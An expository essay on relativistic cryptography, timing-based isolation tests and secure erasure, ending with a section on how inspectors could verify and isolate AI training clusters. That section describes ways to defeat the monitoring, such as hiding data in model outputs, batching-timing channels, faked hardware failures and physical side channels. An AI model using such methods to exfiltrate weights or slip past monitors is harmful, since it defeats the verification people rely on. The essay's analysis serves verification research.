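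The standard method, from the 1980s, uses commitments. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of every country. The verifier picks a border, and she opens the commitments for the countries on either side. He sees two different colours, but learns nothing about her original colouring because she shuffled the colours. If the map can't be coloured, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, and over many rounds he will almost certainly pick such a border. Ordinary commitments depend on a limit on computing power, so this method does too.

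Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, use two provers and two verifiers instead. The provers agree beforehand on a freshly shuffled colouring for each round, with the colours numbered 0, 1 and 2. They split each country's colour into two random numbers that add up to it, where 3 counts as 0 and 4 as 1. For example, if France has colour 0 and Spain has colour 1, they might choose these numbers:

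| Country | First number | Second number | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each verifier names a border and asks the nearby prover for either the first or the second numbers of the two countries. The verifiers use two kinds of test:

- **Are the colours different?** Both verifiers name the same border, but one asks for the first numbers and the other for the second. Here they would get 2 and 0 from one prover and 1 and 1 from the other. The sums are 0 and 1, so the colours differ.
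- **Are the provers consistent?** Both verifiers ask for the same set of numbers, and their borders have at least one country in common. The provers must give the same number for that country.

If the provers can't confer and share no entanglement, they have to follow a plan rather than tailor their answers to each pair of questions. If the two provers' plans disagree about some country, the consistency test will eventually detect the disagreement. If the plans agree everywhere, their numbers define a colouring. When the map can't be coloured, that colouring breaks the rule at some border, and the other test will eventually detect the violation.

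The researchers' network had 588 points and 1,097 links. About half a million rounds were enough to keep the chance of successful cheating below e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

Alikhani and colleagues ran the protocol at two distances. With the pairs 390 metres apart, light takes 1.3 microseconds to travel between them, and the provers' answers came back within 0.84 microseconds. The whole proof took about 2 seconds. With the pairs 60 metres apart, light takes 200 nanoseconds, each round took at most 192 nanoseconds, and the proof took about 1 second. They think that faster chips could eventually reduce the distance to about a metre, which would let a bank customer stretch out both arms and put a chip into each of two slots in a cash machine.

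The 60-metre result has a very small margin and depends on subtracting at least 112 nanoseconds for delays in the verifiers' electronics. This is safer than subtracting a prover's computing time, because the verifiers can measure their own equipment. But if the true delay were only 104 nanoseconds, the round would take exactly as long as light needs to cross 60 metres, leaving no margin.

### Provers who share entanglement

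Alikhani and colleagues' proof covers only cheating provers who share no entanglement. This matters because, as *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* explains, entangled players in similar colouring games can sometimes answer every question as if a network needed fewer colours than it does. Adding a third prover, who has to imitate one of the other two, would stop such cheating, because a particle that is strongly entangled with one partner can't be equally entangled with another. But the best existing proof for that version requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds for the same network, which would take 67,000 years at a million rounds per second.

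Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) needed about 220,000 rounds in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*. They used the older method of committing to every colour, but with relativistic commitments. At site 1, one verifier sends a random multiplier for each point in the network, and one prover uses it to commit to that point's colour, much as Alice commits to her bit. At site 2, the other verifier picks a link, and the other prover reveals the colours at its two ends and the secret numbers that go with them.

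Cheats who share entanglement are harder to catch here than in the older method because the binding is weaker. Under this binding, the chances of opening each colour add up to about 1, which would allow a cheat to open any of the three colours a third of the time. Weng and colleagues therefore calculated the cheats' chances directly. If the verifier picks a bad link, cheats who try to change one of its colours succeed at most about half the time, so the proof takes about twice as many rounds as it would with perfect binding.

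The experiment used two buildings 300 metres apart at Nanjing University, so the provers had 1,000 nanoseconds to respond. The slowest exchange took 880 nanoseconds, or 940 after allowing for the largest possible clock errors. All the rounds together took 0.22 seconds.

"Unconditional security" in the paper's title is a little too strong, however. The security proof assumes that the provers start from a fixed colouring with at least one bad link, and it limits how well they can use entanglement to hide that link. But entangled cheats don't have to start from a fixed colouring. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that such strategies don't weaken a result about puzzles whose solutions are ordinary data. A verifier would still want the proof to cover these strategies, since a cheat can use any strategy. The protocol may well be safe against them, but this proof doesn't show that.

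A team at JPMorganChase took a more practical approach in 2025. In *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification*, the provers are a customer's bank card and the bank's own computer, and the verifiers are a cash machine and a remote server. The researchers tested a prototype at two places 40 metres apart in a Singapore office building, though it needed a separation of only 30 metres. A batch of 600,000 rounds took 1.4 seconds, including 0.04 seconds for the timed exchanges. For now, the researchers assume that no cheat could keep a card entangled with a distant computer. This is reasonable, but it makes theirs another bounded-resource guarantee. They also ran a three-prover version in a laboratory and proved a limit on what entangled cheats can achieve against a modified two-prover protocol.

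Weng and colleagues think it is too early to use any of these protocols for identification. The proofs show that a colouring exists, but a bank would create a network that it already knows can be coloured, and would need to know that the customer has the colouring. This gap seems small for cheats without entanglement, because a plan that passes every test contains a colouring. It is still open for entangled cheats, and *On the Relativistic Zero Knowledge Quantum Proofs of Knowledge* (2024) is about protocols that would close it.

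Identification also brings back the assumption that an impostor has limited computing power. An impostor who can work out a colouring from the public network will pass every test by answering honestly, so the card's security depends on how hard that particular network is to colour. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that the hardest networks take exponential time, but, as Cook reported, it was found to be false in October 2026.

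### What each side has to trust

In Kent's protocols, Alice and Bob each have to trust only their own laboratories, clocks and site positions. Bob doesn't need to assume any limit on the computing power of Alice's agents. Alice has to assume even less, because her bit stays hidden wherever Bob's agents are and whatever they do.

Weng and colleagues suggest that verifiers may need position verification first, in case one prover is secretly next to the other. Such closeness could be a problem over a long fibre network, where the verifiers have to allow for delays in the cable, but not if every answer arrives before light could have travelled between the verifiers' own stations. An answer that reaches station 2 in time can't depend on the question from station 1, even if both provers are in the same room.

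Trusting one's own sites includes trusting them to keep secrets. Bob must keep his random numbers secret until he sends them, because if b leaked early to site 2, Alice could change her bit. For a long commitment, Alice's agents need gigabytes of shared secret numbers. They can load the numbers in one place and then travel, or send them with a courier. If they send them over the internet with ordinary encryption, the commitment is only as well hidden as that encryption allows.

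Clocks are the weakest point of the experiments so far. Most of the experiments synchronised the two sites by GPS, whose signals an adversary can fake. In the 24-hour experiment, the margin for timing errors was 3.3 microseconds, so a fake signal that shifted one of Bob's clocks by more than that could have let Alice's agents confer between rounds. Verbanis and colleagues recommend local clocks, synchronised beforehand by carrying a third clock between the sites. To stay within 3.3 microseconds for a day, the clocks' rates would have to agree to about 4 parts in 100 billion. If the sites were 10,000 kilometres apart, the margin could be a millisecond, and about 1 part in 100 million would be enough.

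Some schemes also need an assumption slightly stronger than the ban on faster-than-light messages. Suppose a device halfway between two others could change how often their results agree, without changing either set of results on its own. The change would show only when someone compared the two sets, and an ordinary signal from the middle device could have reached that person by then, so no message would have outrun light. Physicists call this hypothetical effect jamming. Quantum mechanics rules it out, and so does Adlam and Kent's broader no-signalling assumption, that any group's results depend only on that group's inputs. *Jamming Extensions of Quantum Correlations Lead to Hidden Superluminal Signaling* (2026) shows that with jamming, three cheating provers could open one such commitment as either bit almost every time, so the scheme's security depends on the broader assumption.

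*Quantum Tasks in Minkowski Space* (2012) points out that Alice's agents may jointly choose what she commits to, acting at several places. For example, two agents could each pick a bit, with the commitment depending on whether the bits match. Alice would then be bound to a result that nobody yet knew. This doesn't matter for a coin toss, but it would matter to someone who wanted proof that Alice had already made a prediction.

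### Why collusion doesn't help

Bit commitment assumes that Alice's agents are colluding. They trust each other completely, share all their secrets and may have any number of helpers. Position verification fails under the same assumption because the colluders have enough time to exchange messages before they must answer.

An honest device at the claimed position can't reply until challenges from both sides reach it. The verifiers must set a deadline that allows for this wait, or they would reject the honest device. This gives colluders enough time for the single exchange of messages that their attacks need.

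In a commitment or a proof with two provers, an honest agent can answer from what it already holds, without waiting for news from the other site. The verifier can therefore set a deadline too short for a message to pass between the sites. Without that message, sharing more entanglement stops helping cheats. In the game that Lunghi and colleagues analysed, cheats with 20-bit strings can't win more than 50.07% of the time, however many entangled pairs they share. In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, by contrast, the NIST team had to assume a strict limit on the colluders' entanglement.

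Bob learns much less about the world from this stronger guarantee. He can be certain that two answers were independent, but he doesn't learn where they came from, how many devices took part or whether any of them was the one he had in mind.

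## Can timing show that a computer is cut off?

Distance keeps the agents in a relativistic commitment apart for milliseconds at most, and they can talk freely afterwards. An inspector at a data centre may want more than that, namely evidence that a computer is cut off from the outside world. This could mean any of three things:

- The computer worked out a particular answer without outside help.
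- It has no working connection to the outside at the moment.
- No information in it will ever get out.

A timing test based on the speed of light can directly rule out only outside help, because help has to travel and a short deadline can leave too little time for it to arrive. Passing the test doesn't show that the computer is disconnected, since a computer with a live cable can pass by not using the cable. The test also doesn't show that secrets will stay inside, since data that can't get out within a millisecond may still get out a week later.

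### A deadline for outside help

Suppose the inspector stands next to the computer and sets it a task that takes any machine at least a time t. If the computer passes the task to a helper at distance d, the question and the answer each travel for at least d/c, so the answer can't come back before t + 2d/c. A deadline between t and t + 2d/c therefore rules out help from distance d or beyond.

The added delay is tiny compared with most computing tasks. For a task that takes half a second, the last column shows how much less computing time a helper would need to cancel the delay:

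| Distance to the helper | Least added delay | Saving that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 67 ns | 0.00001% |
| 100 km | 0.67 ms | 0.13% |
| 1,000 km | 6.7 ms | 1.3% |
| 10,000 km | 67 ms | 13% |

A helper on another continent would go unnoticed if its processor needed 13% less time than the local one, and a new generation of chips often improves speed by more than that. The lower limit t on computing time must also hold for machines that share the work, because two computers that can split a half-second task evenly finish in little more than a quarter of a second.

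We cannot derive a useful value for t, the minimum computing time, from physics. That would require a proof that no faster program or chip exists, and such proofs are rare. Even widely trusted beliefs about minimum computing times can be wrong, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 showed. In distance bounding, the verifier avoids this problem by assuming that the prover computes instantly. With a half-second task, that assumption would exclude only helpers more than 75,000 kilometres away.

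### Checksums against the clock

Software-based attestation uses a deadline to check which program a device is running, without relying on a secret key in the chip. In SWATT, a method from 2004, the device reads its own memory in an unpredictable order and combines the contents into a checksum. Malware that has overwritten part of the memory can keep a copy of the original contents elsewhere, but it has to check every read and redirect some of them, which takes extra time. Pioneer, published in 2005, applied a similar idea to the Pentium 4 processor.

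An infected device can avoid the extra work by sending the challenge to another machine, which computes the correct checksum and sends it back. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, point out that a formal security proof for a method similar to SWATT did not solve this problem, because the proof applied only to isolated devices. These methods use timing to check the software, but they need something else to isolate the device.

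*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU. A trusted program on the same server sends the challenges and times the replies. The checksum took 494.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. The researchers set the deadline at 496.4 milliseconds, which an honest GPU would miss about once in 200 runs. Adding one useless instruction to the checksum's main loop raised the average to 497.7 milliseconds, past the deadline.

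The test is very sensitive to tampering on the GPU itself, but much weaker against helpers. The deadline is 2.3 milliseconds after the average run finishes, which is long enough for light to travel 345 kilometres and back. An equally fast GPU 100 kilometres away would therefore usually pass. A GPU 10 metres away would add only 67 nanoseconds, which is too little to detect because normal variation is more than 10,000 times larger.

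Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the task until the margin is smaller than the network delay to any remote machine. If the variation shrank in proportion, a task of about 150 milliseconds would exclude an equally fast GPU 100 kilometres away. Excluding one 10 metres away would require a task of about 15 microseconds, which is only enough time for three passes through a loop that ran 100,000 times in the experiment.

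A faster GPU would still pass the timing test. One that needed 1% less time for the original task would finish 4.9 milliseconds sooner and could be more than 700 kilometres away. One that was twice as fast would save 247 milliseconds, enough for a round trip to the far side of the Earth through ordinary fibre. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and that no faster GPU in the same server can help. These assumptions may suit a cloud customer worried about malware, but an owner who wants to deceive an inspector could overclock the GPU or hide a newer one nearby.

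The experiment also shows how hard it is to establish t. The researchers' hand-written machine code ran more than three times as fast as code from Nvidia's own tools, so a verifier relying on those tools would have set a far too generous deadline. The hand-written code used 99% of the GPU's peak capacity, which leaves little room to run the same instructions faster but doesn't rule out a shorter sequence that gives the same checksum.

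The timed version also lacked a defence against altered programs that compute the checksum from a clean copy of the original. With this defence, the program used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, which leaves room for an attacker's own instructions. The researchers restored full use by lengthening the task to 12.4 seconds, but the verifier then took between 8 and 39 minutes to check the answer.

### Filling the memory

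A faster helper gains almost nothing if the timed task is just to look something up. Proofs of secure erasure can use such a task to clear malware from cheap devices that have no secure hardware. The verifier makes the device fill its memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else, and then checks that the data is there. (The aim is to overwrite the malware, not to make old data unrecoverable in a forensic laboratory.)

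In the first such protocol, from 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik had the verifier send as much random data as the device could hold. The device returned a hash of all the data, computed with a key contained in the last part. Malware could cheat by forwarding everything to a helper, so the protocol had to assume the device was isolated. In practice, this means jamming the device's radio or putting the device in a metal cage.

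Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, used distance bounding to deal with remote helpers. Bursuc and colleagues, who include Trujillo-Rasua, later found that the analysis had overlooked a device that discards data once no future question can ask for it. The simplest of their own protocols works as follows:

1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory, divided into numbered blocks.
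2. It picks a block at random, asks for it and starts a clock. The device looks up the block and sends it back.
3. They repeat this for many rounds, and the verifier accepts only if every block is correct and arrives on time.

If the helper is too far away to receive the question and reply before the deadline, the answer has to come from something closer. This is true even if the helper has unlimited computing power and a full copy of the data, and can rewrite the device's memory between rounds. The verifier can allow almost no time for computing, so it doesn't need to know how fast the helper is.

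Suppose a device with 100 kilobytes of memory hides 6 kilobytes of malware. It has room for only about 94% of the data, so its chance of answering 112 questions correctly is about one in a thousand. The proof also covers devices that try to compress the data, and by its formula, about 120 questions are enough. The guarantee assumes a limit on the device's memory but not on its computing power. An extra memory chip that the verifier doesn't know about would let the malware survive.

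The device must also have no accomplice within the permitted distance. Since it has no secret key, the verifier needs another way to know what is answering, and Bursuc and colleagues suggest identifying the device by sight.

Sending so much data can be slow. In two other versions, the verifier sends only a short seed, and the device computes the blocks from it with a long series of hashes. These versions work only if a device that has thrown away a block can't recompute it before the deadline, so the verifier again needs a lower limit on computing time. The proofs for these versions also treat the hash as a perfectly random function.

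*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small devices, over Bluetooth from a laptop about a metre away. The versions with distance bounding used 71 rounds, enough to guarantee that a device has overwritten 90% of the memory, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. On the fastest device, clearing 8 kilobytes took 29.7 seconds when the laptop sent all the data and 7.2 seconds with the quicker of the seed-based versions. An older protocol that assumes the device is isolated took 1.9 seconds.

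Filling the memory took only 0.6 of the 7.2 seconds. The rest averages about 93 milliseconds per round, long enough for light to reach any place on Earth and return. The experiment measured how long the protocols take to run, not whether they can exclude a helper. Excluding one would require a much faster radio exchange.

Even with a perfect radio, passing the test would not show that the device is offline, because the proof allows it to communicate with its helper whenever the clock is stopped. An inspector can prove that a connection exists by sending a random number in at one end and receiving it at the other. But if the number never arrives, the connection may have been idle.

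### Secrets that leave later

A device that is completely isolated while it runs can still store what it learns and release it later. Barrett, Colbeck and Kent (2012) showed in *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* how this defeats a type of quantum key distribution in which two users buy equipment from a maker they don't trust. The users test the equipment by checking its outputs, much as in a Bell test, and their laboratories block every channel except the ones the protocol needs.

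On the first day, the devices follow the protocol and produce a secret key, but they also keep a record of it. On the second day, the users run the protocol again and publicly compare a random sample of outputs to check for eavesdropping. The maker hides instructions in the incoming quantum signals, causing one device to replace some of its outputs with bits of the first day's key. Suppose the device replaces 10,000 of its million outputs and the users compare 1% of the total. About 100 key bits then become public, and the users may mistake the disturbance for ordinary noise.

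Encrypting the sample stops this leak, but the device can also encode a message in the day it fails. To reveal the bits 1011, the binary form of 11, it works normally for 12 days and makes the protocol abort on day 13. The users can't prevent this by blocking other channels, because anyone who notices that the users have no new key learns the message.

Barrett and colleagues propose giving each user several isolated devices and shortening the final key, so that one device's secrets would not be enough to reveal the key. They conjecture that this works if two users exchange keys only with each other. This approach doesn't protect a merchant who receives a customer's card number one day and deals with an impostor the next. *Quantum Complementarity Approach to Device-Independent Security* (2021) describes a complete solution as an open question, and *The future of secure communications* (2025)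 lists similar partial defences with the same gaps.

Destroying or permanently isolating used devices would work, but Barrett and colleagues consider it costly and often impractical. Secure erasure is cheaper but not thorough enough for keys, because even the 6 kilobytes in the malware example could hold 192 256-bit keys.

### How inspectors would isolate an AI cluster

Future agreements between states may limit which AI models they train. A state could evade such limits by doing undeclared work in a known data centre and smuggling out the results, or by linking several small data centres to act as one large one. Inspectors would therefore need to control what each cluster of chips is connected to.

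Recent proposals for establishing isolation rely on hardware and people, and none of the main ones lists response times among its principal methods. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six broad ways to check what data centres are doing: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They warn that it will probably remain possible to evade the technical methods until much more research and testing is done.

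*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses response times to find out where chips are. To stop clusters from training a model together, it instead suggests limiting how much data can pass between them. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a link to the outside that is fast enough for the text a model produces but too slow for the updates chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access to make sure that nobody had added a faster link.

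*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypted connections that could confirm which chips are linked and limit how many can work together. Ansari reviews another design, which puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip to monitor all data going in and out. Ansari says this design still needs research and development.

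*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for controlling a cluster's traffic. All traffic would pass through a gateway that records a hash of it, and inspectors could later ask the owner to produce the data behind any hash for checking in a secure facility. Because the owner could also encode messages in the gaps between packets, the gateway would hide the original timing by storing packets briefly and releasing them in batches on a fixed schedule. With a 10-millisecond delay on a 100-gigabit-per-second link, the owner could still leak about 1,900 bits per second by varying the number of packets in each batch. Fixing that number would remove most of the leak.

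A much larger leak is possible through the model's answers. Even when inspectors rerun the model to check its output, they have to allow for small differences between runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could use these differences to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. For 200,000 busy GPUs, that comes to about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leak. The owner could also leak data by faking hardware failures and choosing when each one interrupts an answer, but only at about a kilobit per day.

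All these figures depend on the gateway being the only way for data to leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues do not include physical monitoring in their design, and mention radio emissions, signals on power lines and heat as other possible channels. Inspectors would have to trace every cable, shield or monitor the other channels, and keep watching for new connections after the first inspection.
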